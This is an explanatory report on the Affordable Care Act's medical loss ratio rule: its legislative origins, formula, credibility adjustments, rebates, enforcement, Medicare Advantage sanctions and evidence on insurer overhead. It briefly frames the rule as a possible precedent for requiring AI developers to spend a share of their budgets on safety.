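# The Affordable Care Act's medical loss ratio rule as a precedent for mandated AI safety spending

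## What is the medical loss ratio rule, and why was it adopted?

The medical loss ratio rule, often called the 80/20 rule, is a provision of the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 US health reform law. It requires private health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers, on medical care and on improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference. The rule took effect on January 1, 2011.

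Some people who write about AI have proposed a similar rule for AI developers, who would have to devote a fixed share of their budget, revenue or computing power to safety. Few laws that dictate how private firms divide their money apply on this scale or have lasted this long, and economists have studied this one closely. It covered 78.5 million people in 2012, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Delivering Consumers Better Health Care Value for their Premium Dollars* (2014). Insurers still pay rebates under the rule, and KFF's *Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Rebates in the Small Group Market* lists about $274 million for 2024 on small employers' policies alone.

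### Where a $100 premium goes

A premium is the price a customer pays for coverage. An insurer spends most of its premiums on claims, the bills for its customers' medical care. Part of the rest goes to overhead, which includes salaries, advertising and commissions to the agents who sell policies, and the remainder is profit. If an insurer collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on claims and $17 on overhead, its profit is $4. Its medical loss ratio (MLR), the share of premiums spent on claims, is 79 percent. The ratio gets its name because insurers count claims as losses.

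*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses the same $79 to illustrate the rule. An insurer selling to individuals has a minimum of 80 percent, so it owes its policyholders a $1 rebate. An insurer selling to large employers has a minimum of 85 percent, so it owes $6.

The federal formula produces a slightly higher ratio than this arithmetic because it adds spending on quality improvement activities (QIA) to claims and subtracts certain taxes and fees from premiums. QIA is spending other than claims that the regulation treats as care because its purpose is to improve health. If the insurer in the example had spent $1 of its $17 of overhead on an approved programme for managing chronic disease, its ratio would have reached 80 percent and it would have owed no rebate in the individual market.

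The ratio is an average over a block of business, so a customer who paid premiums all year and never saw a doctor gets no rebate if the insurer met the minimum for that block.

### Which insurance the rule covers

Each insurer calculates a separate ratio for each of three market segments in every state where it operates. The individual market serves people who buy their own coverage, while the small-group and large-group markets serve employers. The 2010 law set the cutoff between small and large groups at 100 workers, though it let states keep a cutoff of 50 until 2016.

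The minimum is higher for large groups because one sale to a big employer covers many people, which lowers overhead per person, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015) explains. The same pattern existed before the rule. In 2009 the six largest for-profit insurers together spent 73.6 percent of individual premiums, 81.2 percent of small-group premiums and 85.1 percent of large-group premiums on claims, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementing Health Insurance Reform* (2010). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, gave a practical reason for keeping the segments separate. If an insurer could pool them, it could use a high small-group ratio to offset a low individual one, and people with individual policies would lose rebates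 (NAIC 2010).

A large part of American health coverage falls outside the rule. In a fully insured plan, an employer pays premiums and the insurer pays the claims. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays the claims from its own funds and often hires an insurance company only to process them. The MLR rule does not apply to these plans because the ratio is based on premiums, and the company collects none for bearing risk. The Congressional Research Service estimated that 58.6 percent of people with coverage from private-sector employers were in self-insured plans in 2012.

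Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the federal Medicare programme pays for, has had its own 85 percent minimum since 2014. Published accounts disagree about whether non-profit insurers are exempt. Cicala and colleagues say they are, but the statute makes no exception for them, and the Senate Commerce Committee lists them among the insurers covered.

### What Congress wanted

The rule is section 2718 of the Public Health Service Act, headed *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* in the U.S. Code. Its first part requires insurers to report how they spend premiums, and its second sets the minimum loss ratios and the rebates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put the section into effect through *Health Insurance Issuers Implementing Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Requirements* (2010), which gave the aims as openness about where premiums go, value for policyholders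 and an incentive for insurers to run more efficiently. Supporters expected insurers with high overhead to cut it and charge less.

Much of the pressure for the rule came from Senator John D. Rockefeller, who chaired the Commerce Committee. His staff wrote both of the committee's reports, so they are a sponsor's account, though a well-documented one. At a hearing in June 2009, Wendell Potter, a former executive of the insurer CIGNA, testified that investors punished companies for spending more on care. He said he had seen an insurer's share price fall by 20 percent or more in a day after its first-quarter ratio rose from 77.9 to 79.4 percent. He also cited figures from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers showing that the average ratio of the seven largest for-profit insurers fell from 85.3 percent in 1998 to 81.6 percent in 2008.

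That August, Rockefeller asked the 15 largest insurers for their ratios by state and segment. The biggest for-profit companies declined, calling the breakdown "proprietary" and "business sensitive", so committee staff worked it out from filings with the NAIC. UnitedHealth had told investors that its overall ratio for 2008 was 82 percent. Its ratio in the filings was 84 percent for large groups, 79 percent for small groups and 71 percent for individuals.

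The staff also compared the insurers' public claims with their reports to shareholders. The trade association America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP) was publicising an industry-wide ratio of 87 percent, while the six largest publicly traded insurers had reported ratios between 81.5 and 84.8 percent. Both could be true, since the staff found that the big for-profit companies spent less of their premiums on care than other insurers, but customers of those companies would have learned little from the industry average.

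According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, Rockefeller first proposed a minimum of 85 percent, following a bill by Senator Al Franken, and a House bill contained the same figure. The origin of the split between 80 and 85 percent is less obvious. In December 2009, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reviewed a proposal for a 90 percent minimum. CBO's *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios* addressed when private insurance becomes so tightly controlled that its premiums belong in the federal budget.

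The reform bill already required people to buy insurance, subsidised some of them and set standards for benefits. CBO judged that adding a minimum ratio that forced most insurers to change would leave too little room for variety in plans, prices and sellers. With a 90 percent minimum, CBO would have recorded all health insurance premiums and benefit payments as federal cash flows. It would not do so if the minimum were 80 percent for individuals and small groups and 85 percent for large groups. Six days later, the Senate leadership introduced an amendment with those minimums.

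The minimums were therefore set at the highest level that kept private insurance out of the federal budget. CBO did not estimate how much overhead an efficient insurer needs. It listed ways an insurer below the minimum might respond, including cutting back its efforts to hold down the cost of care, which would conflict with the section's heading.

In the Senate debate, Bill Nelson, a former Florida insurance commissioner, recalled regulating companies that had medical loss ratios in the 60 percent range and spent money on "all kinds of jets, all kinds of padded expense accounts". The Senate passed the amendment on December 22, 2009, and President Obama signed the reform into law in March 2010.

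Overhead was a debatable target even then. Harrington, in *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation under the Affordable Care Act* (2013), calculated that claims had averaged 87.7 percent of premiums across all private coverage since 1965, with little or no trend. Harrington's figures include non-profits and self-insured plans, while Potter's cover seven for-profit companies, so the two do not conflict. Harrington also put the average profit of publicly traded health insurers at 4.1 percent of revenue between 2002 and 2011. At that rate, eliminating profit entirely would produce a one-time premium reduction of about 4 percent. AHIP's foundation paid for Harrington's work, but the arithmetic holds regardless, so any large saving had to come from administration or the cost of care itself. The most room to cut administration was in the individual market, where the six big for-profit insurers were keeping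 more than 26 cents of each premium dollar for overhead and profit.

### State rules before 2011

Before the ACA, 29 states already had some form of minimum loss ratio requirement, with a median minimum of 65 percent, according to Cicala and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service counts 34, but it includes states that only required insurers to report their ratios or that capped administrative expenses.

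Most of these rules applied when an insurer set its prices. The insurer filed its proposed premiums and a forecast of claims with the state, and the regulator checked whether the forecast ratio met the minimum. If claims were lower than forecast, the insurer generally owed nothing. The states also used a simpler formula, claims divided by premiums, with no credit for quality improvement or deduction for taxes.

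A few states went further and checked what insurers had actually spent. *Medical Loss Ratios* (2008), a survey by the consumer advocacy group Families USA, describes how New Jersey enforced its 75 percent minimum. Insurers certified at the start of the year that they would meet the minimum, reported their results afterwards and automatically refunded any shortfall. Refunds in the state's individual market came to $11.6 million between 1993 and 2006. In New York, Oxford Health Insurance agreed in 2008 to return $50 million to 37,000 small businesses for missing a 75 percent minimum in 2006. By 2010, only six states required refunds or credits of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service.

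Elsewhere, setting a minimum did not ensure that insurers met it. Cicala and colleagues found that in states with minimums of 75 percent or more for the individual market, over 40 percent of coverage in 2010, measured in years of enrolment, was in plans that fell short. Some shortfalls are inevitable, because even an honest forecast of claims will sometimes be too high. These insurers may not have broken the law, if it tested only their forecasts. But a shortfall on this scale suggests that approving forecasts did little to control what insurers actually spent.

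Nationally, more than half of the people with individual coverage in 2010 were in plans that spent less than 80 percent of premiums on claims. Fewer were in plans that would have failed the federal test, because its formula produces a higher ratio from the same accounts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the formula raised the average individual-market ratio by 7.5 percentage points in 2010 data.

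### What the federal law changed

The ACA based the test on an insurer's actual ratio instead of its forecast. After each year ends, an insurer now adds up what it collected and spent, and those figures determine the size of any rebate. Regulators don't have to show that a premium was unreasonable before customers get money back. The ACA roughly extended New Jersey's system to the whole country, with a higher minimum ratio.

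Insurers also had to start using the same definitions everywhere. Congress assigned the NAIC to write them, and HHS adopted the NAIC's proposals in full in December 2010, a month before the rule took effect. HHS publishes the resulting reports by state and market segment, the breakdown that the largest insurers had refused to give Rockefeller.

A national minimum mattered because the same company could spend very different shares of its premiums on claims in different states. In 2009, a subsidiary of the insurer WellPoint in New Hampshire spent 87.9 percent of small-group premiums on claims, while another in Virginia spent 66.6 percent.

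States may set minimums above the federal ones, and HHS may lower the individual-market minimum in a state where the 80 percent minimum could destabilise the market, for instance by driving insurers out. Harrington reports that seventeen states applied for a lower minimum in the rule's early years and that HHS granted some adjustment to seven.

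## How is the ratio calculated, and what happens when an insurer falls short?

The current federal formula appears in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, and comes to this:

MLR = (incurred claims + QIA) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees) + credibility adjustment

The calculation also accounts for payments between insurers under the ACA's risk programmes. Smaller insurers may add percentage points to their ratio, called a credibility adjustment. Insurers round the result to a tenth of a percentage point.

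### What each term does

Incurred claims are the cost of the care that customers received during the year, whenever the bills arrive. If insurers counted bills by the date they paid them, the cost of a December operation would often count against the following year's premiums. Insurers therefore count the bills for that year's care that they have paid by the end of the following March and estimate those still to be paid.

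The numerator includes spending on quality improvement because otherwise paying a nurse to phone patients with diabetes would count as overhead, like advertising, and an insurer near the minimum would have a reason to stop the calls. Since 2020, insurers have also been able to count payments that reward customers for choosing a cheaper provider. Cheaper treatment lowers claims and therefore the ratio, and counting the rewards offsets part of that drop.

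Taxes and regulatory fees are subtracted from premiums because the insurer must pay that money to the government, so a tax cut lowers the ratio. When one of its Medicare plans missed its minimum, UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, blamed a federal law that had reduced its taxes for 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS sanctions UnitedHealthcare plan*.

The risk programmes move money between insurers. The permanent one, risk adjustment, takes money from insurers whose customers are healthier than average and gives it to those whose customers are sicker. *Minimum medical loss ratio*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations on minimums and rebates, gives the example of an insurer that earns $200,000 in premiums, pays $15,000 in taxes and fees, has $121,250 in claims and pays a net $17,500 into the risk programmes. Its claims and risk programme payment total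 $138,750, and its premiums after taxes and fees are $185,000, so the regulation gives its ratio as 75 percent. In effect, money that goes towards other insurers' sicker customers counts as spending on care.

Risk adjustment receipts reduce the numerator, which can produce an oddly low ratio for an insurer with very sick customers. In the regulation's second example, an insurer has $90,000 in premiums and $110,000 in receipts, and pays $151,250 in claims. Its ratio under the ordinary method would be about 38 percent. The regulation lets certain insurers in this position count the receipts as premiums instead, which raises the ratio in the example to 75 percent.

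The regulation multiplies the numerator for some kinds of policy that have high overhead compared with the care they cover. The multiplier is 2 for policies that cover people working abroad, so an insurer selling them to large employers can meet the 85 percent minimum by spending 42.5 percent. The multiplier for policies with low annual benefit limits was temporary and fell from 1.75 in 2012 to 1.25 in 2014.

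### A worked example

Suppose an insurer in the individual market collects $110 million in premiums and pays $10 million in taxes and fees. It has $76 million in claims, spends $1 million on quality improvement and is too large for a credibility adjustment. Its ratio is $77 million divided by $100 million, or 77.0 percent.

The minimum is 80 percent, so the insurer is 3 percentage points short. It owes a rebate of 3 percent of its $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees, or $3 million. Customers share the rebate in proportion to what they paid, so someone who paid $5,500 in premiums gets $150.

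Without the tax deduction, the ratio would be 70.0 percent and the rebate would be $11 million instead of $3 million. If the insurer's taxes fell from $10 million to $5 million and nothing else changed, the rebate would rise to about $7 million. An insurer below the 80 percent minimum has to return about 80 cents of each dollar it saves in tax.

### Averaging over three years

The example uses a single year, as the rule did for 2011. Since 2013 insurers have added up the numerators and denominators for the reporting year and the two years before it, then divided one total by the other. Claims vary with how many customers fall ill, which an insurer can't know in advance, and using three years evens out some of that variation.

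Suppose the insurer had $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees in each of the two earlier years and a ratio of 82 percent in both. Its three-year ratio is (82 + 82 + 77) ÷ 300, or 80.3 percent, so it owes no rebate. The $4 million it spent above the minimum in the earlier years more than offsets the $3 million shortfall in the third. If its ratio had been 81 percent in both earlier years, the average would be 79.7 percent and it would owe $300,000.

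That last figure is 0.3 percent of one year's premiums. The ratio covers three years, but the insurer applies the shortfall only to premiums from the reporting year. If it used all three years' premiums, it would repay the same shortfall several times, because each year's results count in three successive averages.

The 77 percent year stays in the average for two more years. If the insurer spent 82 percent in each of the two years before it, it needs 81 percent in the year after it and 82 percent in the following year to keep avoiding rebates. If the insurer instead spent 80 percent in every other year, each of the three averages that include the weak year would be 79 percent, and it would pay $1 million three times, for the same total of $3 million.

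A growing insurer can owe more in total, because it applies later shortfalls to a larger amount of premiums. If its premiums after taxes tripled to $300 million following the weak year, the three rebates would total $4 million. The regulation lets an insurer limit its payment to what it still owes for the years in the average, which would bring the total back to $3 million.

Each rebate goes to the people who paid premiums in the reporting year, who are not necessarily the people who overpaid. Someone who left after the 77 percent year would miss the second and third payments, and someone who joined later would receive them.

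### Help for small insurers

A small insurer's ratio can land far above or below what it expected, depending on whether a few customers have very expensive illnesses. The insurer bears the loss in a bad year and has to pay rebates after a good one, so it could lose money over time even if it set its prices correctly. The credibility adjustment reduces this risk by adding percentage points to the ratios of insurers with few customers.

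The regulation measures an insurer's size in life-years, each equal to 12 months of coverage for one person. Insurers usually add up their life-years over the same three years as the ratio. Those with fewer than 1,000 pass automatically, and those with 75,000 or more get no adjustment. An insurer with a steady 334 customers reaches the lower threshold in three years, though people often describe that threshold as 1,000 customers. The count is separate for each state and market segment, so a national company can qualify as a small insurer in a state where it sells few policies.

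The adjustment is larger for policies with high deductibles, the amounts customers pay for care before their insurance contributes. An insurer selling these policies pays mainly for serious illnesses, so its claims vary more from year to year. It multiplies its basic adjustment by 1.164 if its average deductible is $2,500, by 1.402 at $5,000 and by 1.736 at $10,000 or more.

| Life-years over three years | Steady number of customers | Points added, deductible under $2,500 | Points added, $5,000 deductible |
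|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| 2,500 | 833 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 25,000 | 8,333 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 16,667 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 75,000 or more | 25,000 or more | 0 | 0 |

Insurers whose size falls between two rows interpolate between the two figures. An insurer with 10,000 life-years, a three-year ratio of 77.0 percent and low deductibles has an adjusted ratio of 79.6 percent, so it owes a rebate of 0.4 percent of premiums. If its deductibles averaged $5,000, its adjusted ratio would be 80.6 percent and it would owe nothing. At the extreme, an insurer with 1,000 life-years and $10,000 deductibles can meet the 80 percent minimum with a ratio of about 65.6 percent.

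Because the adjustment can only raise a ratio, it protects small insurers that plan to spend too little as well as those whose claims were low by chance. Chance becomes a less plausible explanation with each year that an insurer falls short, so the regulation withdraws the adjustment from an insurer that missed the minimum in all three years, if it had at least 1,000 life-years in each.

### Who gets the money

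Insurers must pay rebates by September 30 of the following year. They can send a cheque, refund the card or bank account that paid the premium, or take the amount off a future premium. Late payers owe interest at 10 percent a year or the Federal Reserve's lending rate, whichever is higher. If paying would leave an insurer short of capital, its state regulator can ask HHS to postpone the rebate, but the insurer still owes it with interest.

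An insurer doesn't have to send a rebate of less than $5 to a customer in the individual market, or less than $20 to an employer. It must instead divide these small amounts equally among the customers who do receive rebates.

In the individual market, the rebate goes to the person who bought the policy. For employer coverage, it normally goes to the employer, and the rules for using it depend on the kind of employer. State and local governments must use the workers' share of the rebate for the workers' benefit, according to eCFR's *Recipients of rebates*. If workers paid 20 percent of the premiums, the government must use 20 percent of the rebate to reduce their future contributions or pay it to them in cash, normally within three months. The part of the rebate based on former workers' premiums goes to current workers.

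Most private employers come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits. The insurer notifies them that ERISA may restrict how they can use the rebate. Private employers outside ERISA, such as many churches, receive the rebate only if they promise in writing to follow the same approach as state and local governments. Otherwise the insurer pays the whole rebate, including the employer's share, directly to the workers in equal amounts.

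A worker may therefore see a rebate only as a slightly smaller deduction from next year's pay. But workers also receive a notice of the insurer's ratio, the required minimum and the amount owed, so they can learn of a rebate even when the cash goes to their employer.

### Reporting, examinations and penalties

Insurers calculate their own ratios and report them each year to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that administers the rule. CMS checks every report for missing or questionable figures and compares it with the insurer's filing to state regulators, according to CMS's *MLR Examinations*. These checks can reveal an arithmetic mistake, but not whether a payment the insurer listed as a claim really was one.

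CMS examines a small number of insurers in detail, asking for claims and premium files, contracts with related companies and the reasoning behind estimates of unpaid claims. CCIIO, the CMS office responsible, chooses some insurers at random and others because of complaints, requests from states or signs of risk, according to its presentation *Medical Loss Ratios Enforcement Examinations* (2019). The office had carried out just over 50 examinations by January 2019, about five years after the first. States can also conduct examinations, and CMS can accept their results. In 2017 CMS gave ten states grants to help enforce the minimum ratios.

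Small errors in the ratio can greatly change the rebate. Tufts Associated Health Maintenance Organization, a non-profit insurer in Massachusetts, reported a 2019 ratio of 84.9 percent for large groups, just below the 85 percent minimum, and paid a rebate of $623,626. CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination* (2025) put the ratio at 84.4 percent and the rebate at $3,741,479. The correction reduced the numerator by about 0.6 percent, but the rebate grew sixfold because the shortfall rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

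Tufts had made many mistakes. It counted $12.9 million in fees and other payments to doctors and hospitals as claims, although the payments were not for treating patients. Most of this qualified as quality improvement, so moving it to the right category left the ratio unchanged, but $1.8 million was administration. Tufts also failed to deduct overpayments it had recovered from providers. Other mistakes had lowered its ratio, including one that understated large-group claims by $1.8 million.

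Massachusetts treats individuals and small groups as a single market and sets a minimum of 88 percent for it. Tufts had missed that minimum too, and the corrections for that market added another $494,196 in rebates. In all, customers were due $3.6 million more than they had received. CMS issued the report in July 2025, nearly five years after the original rebates were due. CMS relied on Tufts's response to the findings and did not check whether the company had made the changes it promised.

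CMS's *Network Health Plan Final MLR Examination Report* also found errors in a Wisconsin insurer's report for 2017 that affected rebates. Two cases can't establish how common such errors are, especially since CMS examines some insurers because it suspects a problem. But they do show that the routine checks missed errors that examiners later found.

CMS can fine insurers that break the reporting or rebate rules. eCFR's *Amount of penalty* sets a maximum of $100 per day for each person affected, which eCFR's table of adjusted penalties now raises to $144 for inflation. For a violation affecting 10,000 people, the maximum fine would be $1.44 million a day and would exceed the $3 million rebate in the worked example on the third day.

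An insurer can miss the minimum every year without violating the rule, as long as it reports its ratio and pays its rebates on time. An insurer that reports 77 percent, for example, returns the excess it collected but pays no fine, and it can use the money until the rebate is due.

### Medicare Advantage

The Medicare Advantage minimum is harsher on insurers that repeatedly fall short. Insurers calculate a ratio for each of their government contracts and must reach 85 percent every year, with no three-year averaging. eCFR's *Requirements for a Minimum Medical Loss Ratio* includes a similar adjustment for small contracts, which starts at 8.4 percentage points and ends once a contract covers more than 15,000 people for a full year.

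CMS deducts the shortfall from its later payments to the insurer. The government recovers the money because it provides much of the revenue for these plans, and people who paid a premium themselves get no refund. An insurer with the same $77 million in spending and $100 million in revenue after taxes would owe CMS $8 million. High ratios in earlier years would not reduce that amount.

If a contract misses the minimum for three years in a row, CMS bars it from taking new customers. After five years in a row, CMS must end the contract. The suspension is delayed because CMS has to wait for the third year's figures. MMM Healthcare in Puerto Rico, for example, reported ratios of 72.9, 75.4 and 74.1 percent for 2023 to 2025. CMS's *Notice of Enrollment Suspension for Medicare Advantage-Prescription Drug Contract Number H7522* (2026) closes that contract to new customers for 2027.

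CMS has used this sanction at least nine times since 2019. For 2020, it suspended the UnitedHealthcare plan that blamed the tax cut. For 2022, it suspended five plans, three from UnitedHealthcare and one each from Triple-S Advantage and MMM Healthcare, according to Medical Economics' *CMS suspends enrollment to some Medicare Advantage plans*. CMS's *2024 Audit and Enforcement Report* adds Care Improvement Plus, a UnitedHealthcare subsidiary, for 2024 and Wellcare of Missouri for 2025. The MMM contract closing for 2027 is the ninth.

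These suspensions have affected a small part of the market. The three UnitedHealthcare plans suspended for 2022 had about 83,000 members and the MMM plan about 1,200, which BNN Bloomberg (2021) described as tiny fractions of their parent companies' Medicare enrolment. The MMM contract closing for 2027 has no members, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *8 recent Medicare Advantage contract suspensions, terminations*. That list covers two years and includes two insurers whose contracts CMS terminated, but neither case concerned the medical loss ratio.

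Some suspended plans have recovered quickly. Care Improvement Plus could enrol new customers again for 2025 after reporting a 2023 ratio above 85 percent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS lifts enrollment suspension on UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan*. Wellcare reopened for 2026 after its 2024 ratio passed the minimum. It is hard to credit the suspensions for these recoveries, because CMS sent each suspension letter in September of the year the ratio recovered, when most of that year's spending had already happened. However, the companies knew their earlier ratios and may have raised spending because they expected to be suspended.

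Medicare Advantage insurers also gave CMS much less detail for 2018 to 2022, when they reported only their ratio and any amount they owed. CMS changed the regulation in May 2022, and from the 2023 contract year insurers again had to report claims, quality improvement, administrative costs, taxes and revenue separately. They also have to divide claims between standard Medicare benefits, extra benefits and prescription drugs. CMS waits at least 18 months after a contract year ends before publishing the figures, so the detailed data for 2023 could not appear until the middle of 2025.

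## Did insurers meet the ratio, and how much did they pay back?

Most insurers met the minimum ratio from the start. The others paid back a total of $14.4 billion between 2012 and 2025, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026). Rebates are small relative to premiums, equaling about 0.3 percent of them for 2024.

### Rebates by year

Insurers sent the first rebate cheques in 2012, for coverage in 2011. The totals below for years through 2016 come from CMS's *Summary of 2016 Medical Loss Ratio Results*. Those for 2017 to 2023 come from *Billions in ACA rebates show 80/20 Rule's impact*, a tally by the website healthinsurance.org. The 2024 total is from CMS, and the 2025 figure, payable in 2026, is the insurers' preliminary estimate.

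| Year of coverage | Total rebates ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,092 |
| 2012 | 504 |
| 2013 | 332 |
| 2014 | 469 |
| 2015 | 397 |
| 2016 | 447 |
| 2017 | 707 |
| 2018 | 1,370 |
| 2019 | 2,460 |
| 2020 | 2,010 |
| 2021 | 1,030 |
| 2022 | 947 |
| 2023 | 958 |
| 2024 | 1,640 |
| 2025 | 759 (estimate) |

Published totals differ slightly. McCue and Hall (2014), for example, give $513 million for 2012 in *The Federal Medical Loss Ratio Rule*. None of these figures includes the $500 "Obamacare rebate" cheques that the Trump administration promised to about a million people in September 2026. Those cheques refund fees for using the insurance exchanges (Hussein and Swenson, *Trump promises $500 Obamacare rebate checks for 1M enrollees in 30 states*, 2026).

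About 8.6 million people had coverage that earned a rebate for 2024, averaging $192 each. The average was $233 in the individual market, $190 for small groups and $91 for large groups, though employers may keep part of the group rebates. Individual policies cost an average of $577 a month in 2025, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *Profitability of the Individual and Small Group Health Insurance Markets in 2025*, so $233 pays for about 12 days of coverage. At the peak, for 2019, 11.2 million people were due an average of $219, according to Becker's *How much insurers paid in MLR rebates this year, by state*.

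Rebates varied widely by state and insurer. Insurers in nine states owed nothing for 2024, while the average rebate was $46 in Georgia and $703 in Oklahoma. Centene owed $834 million, about half the national total, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026).

Insurers paid back more than three times as much for 2024 as for 2012, mainly because the individual market has grown. Insurers in that market collected about $30 billion in premiums in 2012 and $159 billion in 2024. They returned 0.72 percent of premiums for 2012 and 0.74 percent for 2024. Large-group insurers returned 0.06 percent for 2012 and 0.07 percent for 2024.

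### Why the total rose and fell

Rebates fell after 2011 partly because insurers near or below the minimum raised their ratios. McCue and Hall found that in the individual market, the median ratio rose from 82.5 to 84.5 percent in 2012, and the share of insurers that owed rebates fell from 38 to 32 percent.

The later swings came more from pricing mistakes. In 2014 the ACA opened its exchanges, where people can buy subsidised individual policies, and insurers had to accept customers whatever their health. Insurers had no data to predict how much care these customers would use, and they had to propose each year's premiums about 18 months before that year ended. Many also set low prices to win customers. In *How the ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Rule Protects Consumers and Insurers*, Hall and McCue (2019) calculated that individual-market insurers spent 95 percent of premiums on care and quality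 improvement in 2015 and 2016 and lost 7.4 percent. Rebates in that market fell to just over $100 million a year.

Insurers then raised their rates by an average of about 25 percent for 2017 and 30 percent for 2018. They did so partly because the federal government had stopped reimbursing them for the discounts on deductibles that they must give low-income customers. But they also wanted to return to profit, and many raised rates more than they needed to. The individual market's ratio fell to 86 percent in 2017.

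Rebates rose little at first because of the three-year average. Hall and McCue found that 74 of the 303 insurers that had sold individual policies since 2015 had ratios below 80 percent in 2017. Based on that year alone, they would have owed an average of $258 per member. Their earlier losses reduced the average to $21.55, so they kept $919 million that they would otherwise have paid in rebates.

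Rebates peaked at $2.46 billion for 2019, when the loss-making years had dropped out of the three-year average. McGough and colleagues attribute the high payments made in 2020 and 2021 to overpricing in 2018 and to people using less care than expected during the pandemic. The pandemic can explain only the 2021 payment, because the rebates paid in 2020 depended on results from 2017 to 2019. Rebates halved for 2021 (paid in 2022), the first year whose average excluded 2018. By then insurers had also held premiums flat or cut them while claims caught up.

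The jump for 2024 came entirely from the individual market, where rebates rose by 155 percent. In *Zero-Claim Enrollees Drove 2024 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, Howell and Blase of the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, attribute much of the rise to a surge in 2023 in the number of customers who made no claims all year. They argue that many of these people were enrolled without their knowledge because generous subsidies made it profitable. In states where the share of customers without claims rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, rebates averaged $208 per customer, nearly 16 times the average in states where it rose by less than 5 points.

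That pattern only partly supports their explanation. Differences in the growth of zero-claim enrolment accounted for about 38 percent of the variation between states, and Howell and Blase did not test other causes, such as where Centene sells its policies. Some people file no claims because they are healthy. Howell and Blase make a stronger point about who received the money. They estimate that federal taxpayers fund about 85 percent of these premiums, but the whole rebate goes to the policyholder.

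Individual-market insurers lost $5.5 billion in 2025 but still expected to owe rebates, because the three-year average used to calculate them included 2023 and 2024. Exchange premiums then rose more than 20 percent for 2026, the steepest increase since 2018. If insurers have overpriced again, customers will get some of the money back over the following years.

### How insurers' ratios changed

Cicala and colleagues found that before the rule, the distribution of individual-market coverage across insurers' loss ratios was much the same every year from 2005 to 2010. The share of individual coverage with insurers below 80 percent then fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2013.

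The pattern of the change is better evidence of the rule's effect than its size. Nearly all the movement was among insurers below 80 percent, and many of them ended up close to the threshold, where coverage had not clustered before. A general rise in medical costs would have pushed up high and low ratios alike, so it is hard to explain this pattern without the rule. Cicala and colleagues saw a smaller shift of the same kind among group insurers, but their data combined small and large groups, which have different minimums.

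CMS's figures on compliance look better, because they use the federal formula:

| Market | People whose insurer met the minimum, 2011 | 2013 | 2016 | Average ratio, 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 62.3% | 81.2% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| Small group | 82.8% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Large group | 88.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 90.3% |

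In 2013, 19 percent of people with individual coverage had an insurer that missed the federal minimum. In Cicala and colleagues' data, which use only claims and premiums, 30 percent were below 80 percent.

The average ratio exceeded the minimum in every market in 2011, so the rule put pressure on only some insurers. Much of the rise in the individual market's ratio between 2013 and 2016 came from insurers that charged too little and lost money, so the rule does not account for all the later improvement.

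### Did overhead fall?

Researchers have disagreed about how much overhead fell after 2011. Most of them count profit as part of it.

McCue and Hall give the most favourable account. They found that overhead in the three regulated markets fell by $350 million in 2011 and another $1.4 billion in 2012. Including $1.5 billion in rebates, they concluded that consumers had gained more than $3 billion, though they acknowledged that competition might explain part of the fall in overhead. The $1.4 billion was about 0.5% of premiums, and it helped customers only if they paid less or got more care as a result.

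The 2011 figure also combines increases and decreases. Group insurers cut their administrative costs by about $975 million that year, but their profits rose by more than $1 billion. In the individual market, both fell. Across the three markets, insurers paid brokers almost $300 million (3.5 percent) less in 2012.

For-profit insurers selling individual policies changed most. Their median ratio rose from 71.8 percent in 2010 to 79.0 percent in 2011, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary of an earlier study it supported. Across all individual-market insurers, the median administrative cost fell by 2.6 percent of premiums and the median operating margin by 1.3 percent. The summary links lower administrative costs to the rule only for for-profit insurers in the individual market. Elsewhere, most insurers were already near or above the minimum, and at least part of the savings appears to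 have become profit.

Abraham and colleagues (2014) and, at the Urban Institute, Clemans-Cope and colleagues (2015) also found that ratios rose, according to Cicala and colleagues' review of the research. Both teams compared insurers by their 2010 ratios. Because 2010 was the only year before the rule in their data, they could not tell whether ratios were already rising or whether some insurers' ratios were unusually low that year.

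Day, Himmelstein, Broder and Woolhandler (2015) divided medical payments by premiums for nine large insurers, using the companies' reports to shareholders, and found that the average ratio barely changed. It was 83.04 percent in the three years before the rule and 83.05 percent in the three years after it, according to *Health Law Hasn't Cut Insurers' Rate of Overhead Spending* (2015), published by Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP). PNHP campaigns for a single public insurer, and Woolhandler is one of its founders. The ratio fell at four of the nine companies, including UnitedHealth and Aetna, and rose markedly only at Centene, whose business was then mainly Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

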